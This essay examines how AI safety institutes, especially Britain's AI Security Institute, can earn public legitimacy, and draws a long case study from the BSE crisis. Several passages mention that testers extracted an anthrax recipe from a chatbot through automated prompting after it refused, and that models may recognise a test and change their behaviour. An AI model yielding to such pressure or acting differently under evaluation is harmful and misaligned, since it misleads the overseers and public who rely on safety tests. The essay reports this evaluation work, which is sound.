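# Building public legitimacy for AI safety institutes before a first major failure

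## AI safety institutes and the meaning of public legitimacy

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. The first opened in the United Kingdom in November 2023, and governments in ten other countries have set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Their names vary and keep changing. The British institute has replaced "safety" with "security", and its American counterpart now uses neither word.

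AI safety institutes work on questions that most people cannot check for themselves, such as whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen or whether a new model can break into a company's network. Ministers, hospital managers and voters have to decide whether to rely on the findings. The institutes' public standing therefore has practical consequences, because a correct warning won't protect people if they don't believe it, and believing a mistaken reassurance can do a good deal of harm.

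### How an evaluation works

An institute's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be pushed into doing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for its new institute to test: abilities that would help criminals or weapon-makers; effects on society, such as manipulation and biased output; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of control, where the people in charge can no longer restrain a system.

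A test from April 2026 shows how this work usually proceeds. Anthropic, an American developer, had built a model named Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), depends on developers' agreement and could not order Anthropic to hand over the model, but Anthropic agreed to share it. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, as The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

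Once testers have access to a model, they need tasks that stand in for the real harm. One of AISI's hacking tasks is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. That spring, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, summarized them as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

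In one test of safeguards, described by The New York Times, four AISI testers asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. AISI reports such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025.

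AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, since it would be dangerous to publish a working method for getting an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot. But it also means that the public never sees some of the best evidence that the institute is useful.

### Evaluator, adviser, regulator

An evaluator establishes facts about a system, an adviser tells people in power what those facts mean, and a regulator can compel action, such as by refusing a licence, fining a company or taking a product off the market. AISI evaluates and advises. The government decided at the start that AISI would not regulate, designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. AISI has kept to this. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026),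 which set out the controls it believed developers most urgently needed, and said that it did not seek to mandate any of them.

AISI's advice can go well beyond its tests. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister's office published a letter from AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham cited it to a parliamentary committee the same day, and *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried the main passages. The directors said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The first claim is a forecast,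 and a reader could accept every measurement AISI has made and still reject it, because trusting AISI's hackers does not in itself give a reader reason to trust its forecasters.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a precedent for AISI. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but these had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison is partly right, because AISI's more than a hundred technical specialists give the state expertise that it lacked. But the inspectors could enter a mill and penalise its owner, whereas AISI has no power to enter an AI company's premises or penalise the company.

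The public is unlikely to distinguish between the three roles. People who read that the government's institute has tested a model may well assume that it has certified the model. If the model then did serious harm, AISI would have to explain, truthfully, that it had never approved the model and could not have blocked it, but this would sound like an excuse.

### The British institute and its counterparts

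The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that they told him the pace of development had surprised even them. A government team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, had started work that April. In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that AISI would build on the taskforce. Its mission, according to its founding paper, was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

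The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under a Labour government. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", such as the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle wrote that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which had put biased output and effects on democracy among the first things to evaluate. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), by OECD analysts, describes the same change as a broadening of the mandate. Each account is partly right. Kyle gave the institute a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, while the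 language of bias and discrimination dropped out. Yet AISI's researchers went on to study how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions, which has little to do with weapons. The institute needs the public to understand its purpose, but it had given them two official descriptions of its remit in sixteen months.

AISI has since changed departments as well. In July 2026 Burnham, who had just become prime minister, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI had been part of since its founding. Responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, which announced the change in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). At the end of November AISI's website still listed it under the old department.

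The leadership has changed too. Adam Beaumont came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ to replace the founding director, Oliver Ilott, on an interim basis, and returned there in 2026. Henry de Zoete succeeded him, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had led the creation of the institute as Sunak's adviser on AI, and Burnikell had been head of safety in the taskforce that preceded it. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute, is its chair. Jade Leung, for years its chief technology officer and more recently also the prime minister's adviser on AI, left both posts at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

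AISI is well funded compared with similar bodies. The New York Times put its government backing at £360 million, against about $10 million in 2026 for its American counterpart. The £360 million seems to be a total over several years, so the gap is narrower than these figures suggest, though still wide. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is very good pay for the civil service but modest for the companies whose models they test.

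That American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still ignoring the change in December, and NIST's web pages use both the old abbreviation and the new one. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests American and foreign models for risks to national security. But NIST, in *Center for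 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also gives it the tasks of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to secure American dominance in international standards. British or Japanese readers have reason to consider those tasks when they read its test results. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator as well as an evaluator. It enforces the EU's AI Act on the developers of general-purpose models, and the act lets the Commission demand information from them, evaluate their models and fine them. The EU nonetheless joined the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia in founding an international network of institutes in 2024. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes. The network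 has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### Legitimacy and its neighbours

Legitimacy, trust, trustworthiness, credibility and reputation are different things, and an institution can have one without another. Writers on regulation use the words loosely, often as synonyms.

Legitimacy is an institution's entitlement to do its job. It can be normative, meaning the entitlement holds or fails regardless of what people think, or perceived, meaning it exists to the extent that people believe in it. Legitimacy differs from trust, which is a willingness to rely on an institution whose work one cannot check. A taxpayer can accept that the tax office is entitled to assess her and still doubt its arithmetic. Conversely, every researcher might trust METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests whether models could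 copy themselves and operate on their own, but it would still have no standing to decide which models a country should allow.

Trust is an attitude people hold towards an organisation, and trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify their trust. Credibility is narrower than either because it applies to particular statements. A company with a poor record of candour is still credible when it announces that its own product is faulty. Reputation is what an audience believes about an organisation's character and past conduct, and people rely on it when they cannot judge a new statement on its merits.

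### Where legitimacy comes from

The sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) defines legitimacy as people's general assumption that an organisation's actions are proper or desirable by the norms of their society. It distinguishes three grounds for that assumption. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people support it because they benefit from it. It has moral legitimacy when they judge that it does the right thing, in the right way, through the right sort of people. Cognitive legitimacy involves hardly any judgement, because the organisation simply makes sense to people or they take it so much for granted that its absence would seem strange.

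AISI has a fair amount of pragmatic legitimacy with developers. Xander Davies, who leads its attacks on safeguards, told The New York Times that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us", and companies benefit from learning about holes before release rather than after. Sunak made the moral case in the same article, arguing that companies cannot mark their own homework and that the job belongs to democratic institutions. AISI can have very little cognitive legitimacy. People take a medicines regulator for granted, but many could reasonably ask why the country has an institute for AI security, and what became of the one for AI safety. Suchman thought that legitimacy gets harder to obtain, and harder to lose, as one moves from the pragmatic to the cognitive. If he was right, AISI's strongest support at present is the kind most easily lost, since it lasts only as long as developers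 find the arrangement useful and their own government lets them continue. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and 17 days passed before access resumed.

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' say in what a government does, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how well, openly and accountably officials do their work. In her account, input and output legitimacy can each make up for a lack of the other. Good process does little to make up for a lack of either, because hardly anyone notices it, but secrecy or corruption in the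 process can discredit both.

This scheme is awkward to apply to an AI safety institute. AISI's input legitimacy is weak and indirect. An elected government created it by announcement, and ministers answer for it in Parliament, but no statute defines its duties and the public had no part in choosing them. Its output is mostly invisible because it consists of harm that did not occur, whereas an aviation regulator can at least point to the accident rate. The evidence on throughput is mixed. AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, and other governments' institutes use it. CEPA takes this as a sign that AISI publishes its methods and findings. But releasing test software does not reveal the results of a given test, and The New York Times found that much of the research stays private. If Schmidt is right about the asymmetry, AISI will get little credit for the openness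 of its software and could lose a lot of legitimacy over one badly explained secret.

### Whose opinion counts

*Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguishes between an agency's audiences, whereas Suchman, Scharpf and Schmidt all tend to speak of society or citizens as a whole. Carpenter defines a government agency's reputation as a set of beliefs about its particular capacities, intentions and obligations, and these beliefs differ between audiences. Some audiences care whether the agency gets results, others whether its science is good, whether it treats people decently or whether it follows its own rules. The same act may please one audience and alarm another, as when a quick approval delights patients waiting for a drug and worries pharmacologists.

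Carpenter used reputation to explain the FDA's power over drug companies. That power came partly from statute, but also from what the companies believed about the agency's staff. They designed trials to satisfy reviewers whose judgement they respected and feared. This is somewhat encouraging for AISI, which has no statute. Its audiences include the developers, ministers, the intelligence agencies, the White House, other institutes and academic researchers, and a good reputation among them can give it access that the law does not. But the FDA could also refuse to approve a drug, while AISI has only its reputation to rely on.

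Most of what is known about that reputation comes from people close to the work. CEPA's favourable account relies on Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, and on a co-founder of Anthropic, who praised outside testing in general. It also cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, which judged AISI's work "world-leading". This is better evidence because Ada Lovelace had no stake in the answer, but like the other two sources, it is not evidence of what the general public thinks.

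### Trust in the right places

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later work that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust, since people do well to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. On this view, AISI should not aim simply to raise its standing with the public, or measure its success by opinion polls. An institution cannot produce well-placed trust by itself, because other people decide whether to trust it, but it can be trustworthy and provide evidence of this that outsiders can use. O'Neill also insisted that people trust someone to do a particular task, so a question about whether they trust AISI should specify what they would trust it to do.

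AISI's own tests show why that reply matters. When its testers get a recipe out of a chatbot, the safeguard has failed, and accepting that result requires little trust in the testers. When they get nothing, the safeguard may be sound, the testers may have run out of time or ideas, or the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour, a possibility that AISI itself studies. People who place their trust well would therefore rely heavily on AISI's reports of danger and much less on any report that danger is absent. The founding paper comes close to this view. The government admitted there that evaluations may not reveal the full extent of a model's capabilities or give assurance that safeguards are effective, so a public that took a clean result as proof of safety would be trusting AISI more than the government did. The government also promised that the institute would be clear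 about these limits.

### Three cases

These distinctions should be able to describe bodies whose standing doesn't match their merits. The credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are a good first test because they too were evaluators, judging how likely a bond was to default. Pension funds relied on their ratings and American regulators wrote them into financial rules, but the agencies took their fees from the banks whose products they rated. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. In 2006 the agencies had trust, credibility and a good reputation. They also had strong cognitive legitimacy, since investors took the ratings for granted. But they lacked trustworthiness, so O'Neill's point applies strongly here, and a campaign to increase confidence in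 them would have made matters worse. The case also qualifies Suchman, because the kind of legitimacy that is hardest to lose also stops people from looking for problems, even one as visible as the agencies' dependence on the banks.

At the other end is the sound body that few people have heard of. The UK Accreditation Service checks the laboratories and certifiers that check many products and services, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to certify firms that test AI. If it does its job well, it may have public legitimacy in the normative sense, since the government appointed it and it works by published standards. Whether it has legitimacy in the perceived sense is unclear, because people cannot judge whether a body is entitled to its role if they do not know that it exists, and their silence is at most untested acceptance. This obscurity does no damage while the people who rely on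 the body directly know how good its work is, but it would in an emergency, when the body had to address the public itself and had no reputation to draw on. AISI, which is admired by developers, ministers and security specialists, is probably closer to this case than to the first.

The hardest case is a body that experts believe and the public does not. The FDA has long held that the genetically modified foods on the American market are as safe as other foods. In a 2015 Pew Research Center report, 88% of the scientists surveyed said such foods were safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. On O'Neill's account, this looks like misplaced distrust of a trustworthy judge, and on the narrow question of safety it probably is. But some people who rejected the foods objected to corporate control of seed or to the lack of labels that would let them choose, and evidence of safety does not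 address those objections. In Carpenter's terms, the agency had a good technical reputation but a poor moral one, and in Scharpf's terms, it offered output legitimacy to people who wanted input into the decisions.

AISI could face the same problem. It measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyber-attack. Someone who worries about her job, or who thinks companies should not be building these systems at all, can accept the measurements and still feel that the institute has not addressed her concern. Better tests would not win her over, nor should better publicity. She would need some reason to think that the institute, or the government behind it, had listened to her concern.

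Public confidence in an institute is worth having when people outside the field rely on it for the tasks it does well, and for reasons that would hold up under scrutiny. Most of the bodies that have something like this confidence today gained it late. The UK Food Standards Agency, which began work in 2000, and the European Food Safety Authority, created in 2002, both exist largely because of BSE, or "mad cow disease", and the officials who had told people not to worry about it. Suchman treated repairing lost legitimacy and gaining it for the first time as separate problems. A body founded after a scandal has at least one advantage in repairing legitimacy, because everyone knows what went wrong and it can promise to do the opposite. AISI has no discredited predecessor to contrast itself with. Its mission is to prevent surprises, and it can do that only if people are prepared to listen before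 one happens.

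## The BSE crisis and the failure of official reassurance

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It is caused by a prion, a misfolded protein that makes healthy copies of the same protein misfold, eventually leaving the brain full of microscopic holes. Ordinary cooking does not destroy prions, and in the 1980s vets could confirm the disease only by examining the brain of a dead animal. An infected cow usually seems healthy for four or five years, then becomes nervous and unsteady and dies within months. Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is the human form, and nearly all its victims caught it by eating products from infected cattle. Symptoms took roughly a decade to appear, sometimes longer, and vCJD is always fatal.

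Variant CJD, the human disease linked to BSE, has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom. By 2000 farmers had lost more than 170,000 animals to BSE, according to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), and precautionary culls brought the total slaughtered to over four million. The government expected its net costs to reach about £3.7 billion by 2002. Consultants estimated that the British economy lost between £740 million and £980 million in the first year after the link to humans became public.

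For years before that link emerged, ministers told people that beef was safe. Most of them believed it and could cite eminent scientists, so a body like AISI can learn more from this case than from a plain cover-up.

### A new disease in cattle

In November 1986, pathologists at the Central Veterinary Laboratory in Weybridge, part of the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), recognised a new disease in cattle. The brains of the affected cows resembled those of sheep with scrapie, a prion disease that British flocks had carried for more than 200 years. In December the head of pathology, Ray Bradley, warned in a confidential note that a cattle version of scrapie could hurt exports and might have implications for people.

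For much of the first half of 1987, senior staff limited what the laboratory's scientists could tell outside vets and researchers about the disease. The first full scientific description appeared in the *Veterinary Record* at the end of October. The delay made the disease harder to track, because a vet who had never heard of BSE might blame a cow's staggering on a mineral deficiency and not send its brain to Weybridge.

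By the end of the year John Wilesmith, the laboratory's epidemiologist, had traced the disease to meat and bone meal, a protein supplement made from the remains of slaughtered animals. Farmers fed it to cattle, so infected cattle were infecting others through the feed. The government banned the feeding of ruminant protein to ruminants from 18 July 1988, after giving the feed trade about five weeks to clear its stocks.

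Sick cows could still legally be used for human food. In February 1988, MAFF officials proposed slaughtering them and destroying the carcasses, but the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, was reluctant to pay farmers compensation and wanted the opinion of the government's chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson. Acheson's department first heard about BSE that March, about sixteen months after the pathologists recognised it. Acheson advised ministers to set up a panel of outside scientists, and they asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to chair it.

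The panel, known as the Southwood working party, first met on 20 June. Ministers received its first letter two days later, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. In it, the working party told them to have suspected cattle slaughtered and disposed of, and compulsory slaughter began on 8 August. The outside experts took two days to answer a question that the ministry had had for four months. The BSE Inquiry later found that the government sometimes sought expert advice when it could have decided "more swiftly and satisfactorily" by itself.

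### What Southwood's panel concluded

The panel had four members, none of them a specialist in prion diseases. In their full report, delivered in February 1989, they concluded that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". Nobody could test this directly, so they argued from scrapie, a disease of sheep. They thought BSE had probably come from scrapie-infected sheep in cattle feed, and people had eaten such sheep for two centuries with no sign of harm. They therefore expected that BSE would probably behave the same way and that cattle would prove a "dead-end host", an animal that catches the disease but does not pass it on.

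This was a reasonable guess, but it had two weak points. A prion that has crossed from one species to another may be able to infect animals that it could not infect before, so the long record with sheep was not conclusive evidence about cattle. The guess also assumed that BSE came from scrapie, and the inquiry later concluded that it probably did not. Southwood's panel knew that it was guessing, and wrote that if its assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

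The panel's practical advice was harder to defend. It recommended that makers of baby food leave out certain cattle organs, but did not recommend keeping them out of food for anyone else. Parents might have asked why organs considered too risky for babies were acceptable for older children. Southwood later told a journalist that the panel had thought a general ban "a no-goer", because MAFF already considered its proposals "pretty revolutionary". The scientists had limited their advice to what they thought the ministry would accept, and readers of the report could not tell where they had done so.

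They also made a forecast that was easy to check. They expected 17,000 to 20,000 cases of BSE in all.

### From "most unlikely" to "safe"

Southwood's qualified judgement became an unqualified promise in small steps, several of which appear in Parliament's written answers from 1989.

In mid-February, when ministers had just received the report but not yet published it, MAFF told Parliament that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans", according to Hansard. This was true, but it carried very little information. If an infection takes ten years to produce symptoms, there will be no evidence of human cases two years after its discovery, whether or not people are catching it. The British public could easily have taken the statement to mean that scientists had looked for transmission and ruled it out. In their letter to Burnham, AISI's directors treated a similar gap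 in knowledge as a reason for concern.

When the government published the report, MacGregor gave Parliament a long summary, which Hansard prints in full. He included the report's caveat but changed the implications of a mistake from "extremely serious" to "serious". He first said that the risk to humans "appears remote". A few paragraphs later, on the same evidence, he said that it "is very remote" and described the government's further precautions as "a matter of extreme prudence".

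On 4 April the Labour MP Ron Davies asked whether MAFF had assessed the danger of eating products from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet show signs of it. It was probably the most important question anyone asked that year, because the slaughter policy caught only visibly sick animals, and beef cattle usually went to the abattoir at two or three years old, before symptoms would have appeared. According to Hansard, the junior minister Donald Thompson replied that the Southwood report had concluded that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. He gave no caveat, and he did not say whether MAFF had assessed the danger from apparently healthy animals.

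None of these statements was a lie, and each could be defended by citing the one before it. Together they made a provisional opinion look like an established fact. After a few months, a minister who restored the caveat would have seemed to be announcing bad news.

### The offal ban

Ministers did go further than their advisers had recommended. In June 1989 MacGregor announced that the government would ban the use in human food of the cattle organs thought most likely to carry the infection, including the brain, spinal cord, spleen and tonsils. The ban took effect in England and Wales that November. It was the most important protection the public received, and it probably saved lives.

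But MacGregor weakened the rule by the way he presented it. According to Hansard, he reminded Parliament that Southwood's group regarded the risk to humans as remote, and he again used the phrase "extreme prudence". Slaughterhouse workers and local inspectors could reasonably conclude that the rule was for show. The BSE Inquiry found that officials never told the people who had to implement and enforce the precautions that BSE might pose a risk to humans, and that the widespread belief that it was harmless to people affected how rigorously they applied them.

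The ban also changed what the government's reassurance meant. Southwood's panel had said that BSE was unlikely to infect people. Once the ban was in force, ministers could say that beef was safe even if BSE could infect people, because the dangerous parts had been removed. That was true only if slaughterhouse workers, doing a messy job at speed, removed those parts reliably. Ministers used the same words for both claims, so the public did not learn that its safety now depended on how well slaughterhouses did this work.

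Slaughterhouses often did a poor job of removing the banned offal. They split carcasses down the spine, which could leave pieces of spinal cord behind. Processors then used machines to strip the last scraps of meat from the backbone, and this "mechanically recovered meat" went into cheap burgers, sausages and pies. The government did not ban its production from cattle backbones until December 1995, six years after the offal ban. Unannounced inspections that year had found failures at many slaughterhouses, including spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had stamped as fit to eat.

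The rules on animal feed also failed to keep all cattle remains out of cattle feed. Mills that made cattle feed also made pig and poultry feed, which could still contain those remains, and traces passed into the cattle feed through shared equipment. Officials had assumed that a cow would need to eat a fairly large dose to become infected, but experiments later showed that a gram of infected brain was enough. More than 40,000 cattle born after the 1988 feed ban developed BSE.

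### A burger and a committee

In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat in Bristol had died of a similar brain disease. No such disease had been known in cats, and pet food was the obvious suspect. Some schools stopped serving beef, and France, West Germany and Italy soon restricted British beef. Acheson announced that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could safely eat beef. John Gummer, MacGregor's successor as agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter Cordelia a hamburger in front of the press. *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety* (Ansell and Vogel, 2005) calls the event emblematic of a public relations fiasco.

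The photograph of Gummer feeding a burger to his child became infamous only because of what happened later. At the time, it was effective communication, since people who cannot judge the science can still judge whether a father is sincere, and Gummer very probably was. But his sincerity was not evidence that he was right. The photograph also made his message harder to revise than a stated probability would have been.

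The government had by then created the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a standing panel of scientists under the virologist David Tyrrell, who had earlier chaired a committee on BSE research. SEAC had more relevant expertise than Southwood's panel and could revisit its advice as evidence came in. But ministers and officials asked it whether beef was safe to eat, as well as questions about prions. In July 1990 it advised that beef was safe. It also considered the meat recovered from backbones and saw no need for further restrictions. That advice assumed that slaughterhouses would remove the spinal cord properly, though the scientists had no special knowledge of whether slaughterhouses would do so.

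Critics outside government were treated badly. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, called for the slaughter of every affected herd and predicted a human epidemic. In 1990 a committee of MPs suggested that he had lost touch with the real world. Lacey exaggerated, and his worst predictions did not come true, but he was right, contrary to the government's position, that people could catch BSE from food.

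### March 1996

Stephen Churchill, aged 19, died in May 1995 of what doctors later identified as variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD). More cases followed in people far younger than the usual victims of CJD. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, was still saying on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from eating beef.

The Edinburgh unit that monitored the human disease told SEAC in March 1996 that it had found ten cases of what appeared to be a new variant. On 20 March Dorrell told the House of Commons that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. Beef sales fell by about 40% almost at once, and within a week the European Union had banned British beef exports worldwide. Scientists could not say how bad the outbreak would get, and a year later epidemiologists were publishing forecasts that ranged from 75 deaths to 80,000.

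The BSE Inquiry wrote that the public "felt that they had been betrayed" and that confidence in government statements about risk had also been damaged. People had two reasons to feel this way. Some had been harmed, and nobody could say how many more would be. They had also relied on official assurances when deciding what to feed their families, and those assurances left out what the government's own experts had said about the possibility that they were wrong.

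### Four separate faults

The BSE crisis involved at least four distinct failures, and a public body could avoid any three of them and still commit the fourth. Accounts of the crisis often treat them as one, as if a single reform could have fixed them all.

MAFF was responsible for both the prosperity of farming and the safety of food. This could skew its officials' judgment without making anyone corrupt. They dealt with farmers and exporters every week, so they could picture the economic damage of a beef scare in detail, whereas the human victims were hypothetical and, on the best advice available, probably did not exist. They also remembered December 1988, when a junior health minister, Edwina Currie, said that most British egg production was infected with salmonella. Egg sales collapsed and she resigned within two weeks. When the government received Southwood's report two months later,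 it had good reason to think that alarming people about food could hurt both the industry and ministers. AISI had a milder form of this conflict in its first years, when it sat inside the department that was also trying to attract AI investment to Britain.

The scientific advisers also made policy judgments. Southwood's panel left out a ban that it thought politically impossible, and SEAC gave a verdict on whether beef was safe, which depends on how much risk people should accept as well as on how large the risk is. This suited ministers, who could say that they were following expert advice. But it left nobody clearly responsible for the decision, because ministers were relying partly on scientists who had already adjusted their advice to what ministers would choose.

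Uncertainty disappeared from public statements largely because the advice was shortened each time it was repeated. A press officer shortens a report, a minister shortens the press release, and the qualifications are usually the easiest part to cut. This could have happened even with an independent agency and perfectly candid advisers.

Finally, the government did not properly enforce its rules or revisit the judgement on which they rested. Southwood had given an upper estimate of 20,000 cases and predicted that cattle would be a dead-end host. In March 1989 Thompson told Parliament that the number of new cases would probably stay at its current level until 1993 and then decline, according to Hansard. There had been 2,888 confirmed cases by that February. The total passed 20,000 during 1990, and in 1992 alone there were about 37,000. The case of the cat also strongly suggested that cattle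 were not a dead-end host. Neither failed prediction proved that people could catch BSE, but both rested on the same understanding of the disease as the reassuring conclusion about human health. By the end of 1990 that understanding looked doubtful, yet ministers went on citing the conclusion for another five years.

This last fault seems the least excusable to a modern reader, since correcting it required no foresight. It is also the one an evaluation body could most easily repeat. An AI safety institute might correctly report that a model could not carry out a certain attack, and developers, ministers and journalists might still be quoting that result a year later, when better tools let people get more out of the same model.

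### Three explanations

The Labour government elected in 1997 set up a public inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips, with June Bridgeman, a former civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a geneticist. The BSE Inquiry published its sixteen-volume report in October 2000 and concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". It found that ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction, so they ran a "campaign of reassurance", which the inquiry judged a mistake. It also found that most of those responsible "emerge with credit" and that MAFF had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers.

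There is good evidence for the central finding that the government did not knowingly endanger the public. It published Southwood's report in full, and MacGregor repeated the report's caveat to Parliament at least once. He then brought in an offal ban that his advisers had not asked for. Gummer, his successor, would not have fed beef to his daughter if he had secretly thought it was dangerous.

The finding about favouring farmers is less secure. Southwood himself disagreed with it in *Too secret...too late*, writing that MAFF "was too optimistic and too inclined to take a 'soft' line with industry". He blamed this for excessive secrecy, a late start, a wish to keep research in-house and an over-optimistic reading of scientific advice. He had an interest in saying so, because the more MAFF misread his report, the less the report itself was to blame, but he had also worked closely with the ministry.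 The two judgements are compatible if the inquiry meant only that MAFF had no policy of favouring farmers, since a ministry can favour an industry by habit. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* noted that Phillips let the scientists off very lightly, while civil servants fared much worse.

Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, who study science policy, think the inquiry accepted too much of the government's account of itself. In *BSE: Risk, Science and Governance* (2005), they argue that MAFF decided early on to protect the meat trade and limit public spending, then used scientific advice to justify this. On their reading, the advice tended to fit the policy because MAFF chose the questions and many of the advisers, and controlled much of the research. They therefore reject the explanation that ministers were misled by mistaken science.

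The events of 1988 and 1989 support much of this. MacGregor hesitated over compensation while sick cattle went into food, the health department heard about the disease very late, and Southwood came close to admitting, with his "no-goer" remark, that policy had shaped the advice. The offal ban is harder to reconcile with van Zwanenberg and Millstone's view, because it imposed costs on the industry and went beyond what the scientists had recommended. They reply that it mostly covered tissues with little commercial value and left out others that might have carried infection. That explains the ban's limits better than it explains why ministers introduced it. Their account is strongest as a description of how an organisation with a settled preference avoids learning things that would challenge that preference. This can happen without anyone planning it, and on that reading their account doesn't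 contradict Phillips on honesty. People in MAFF sincerely believed that the risk was remote partly because MAFF was badly placed to find out otherwise.

In her essay *Civilization and Madness* (1997), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, called the crisis a "civic dislocation", which Ansell and Vogel summarise as a collapse of trust in public authority. Jasanoff meant a mismatch between what people expected their institutions to do for them and what those institutions did, which led citizens to look elsewhere for guidance. She thought the British had traditionally trusted people of good character and sound judgement, such as a minister or a distinguished professor, more than formal procedures that outsiders could inspect. That made Gummer's burger a natural way to try to reassure the public. It also left the public with little else to rely on when the people they trusted turned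 out to be wrong.

Events in the weeks after the announcement fit her account well. McDonald's stopped using British beef within days. SEAC had advised that meat from cattle over 30 months old could still be sold if specially licensed plants removed the bones. Retailers and farmers' leaders did not think this would bring customers back, and in April the government kept such cattle out of the food supply altogether. Ministers had said for years that they followed the science, but this decision followed the supermarkets' view of what customers would accept. *Recuperating from BSE* (2006) similarly finds that the crisis quickly became a question of trust in government and science more than in food. It also reports that the United Kingdom went on to have the highest levels of trust in food safety in Europe, and attributes this partly to the power of large retailers and partly to the new Food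 Standards Agency. The trust lost in 1996 could be rebuilt, then, at least where food was concerned.

Jasanoff's essay came out before the inquiry had opened the government's files, and it does little to explain why officials got the science wrong. It better explains why the error did so much damage. Governments often misjudge risks without the public feeling betrayed, but in this case the government had asked people to rely on ministers' personal confidence and given them no way to check whether it was justified.

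The finding that nobody lied about BSE is the most uncomfortable part of the record for an institute that wants public confidence, because it suggests that honesty is not enough. MAFF's ministers intended to be honest, as AISI's staff presumably do, and the ministers' individual statements mostly were honest.

### What better institutions could have changed

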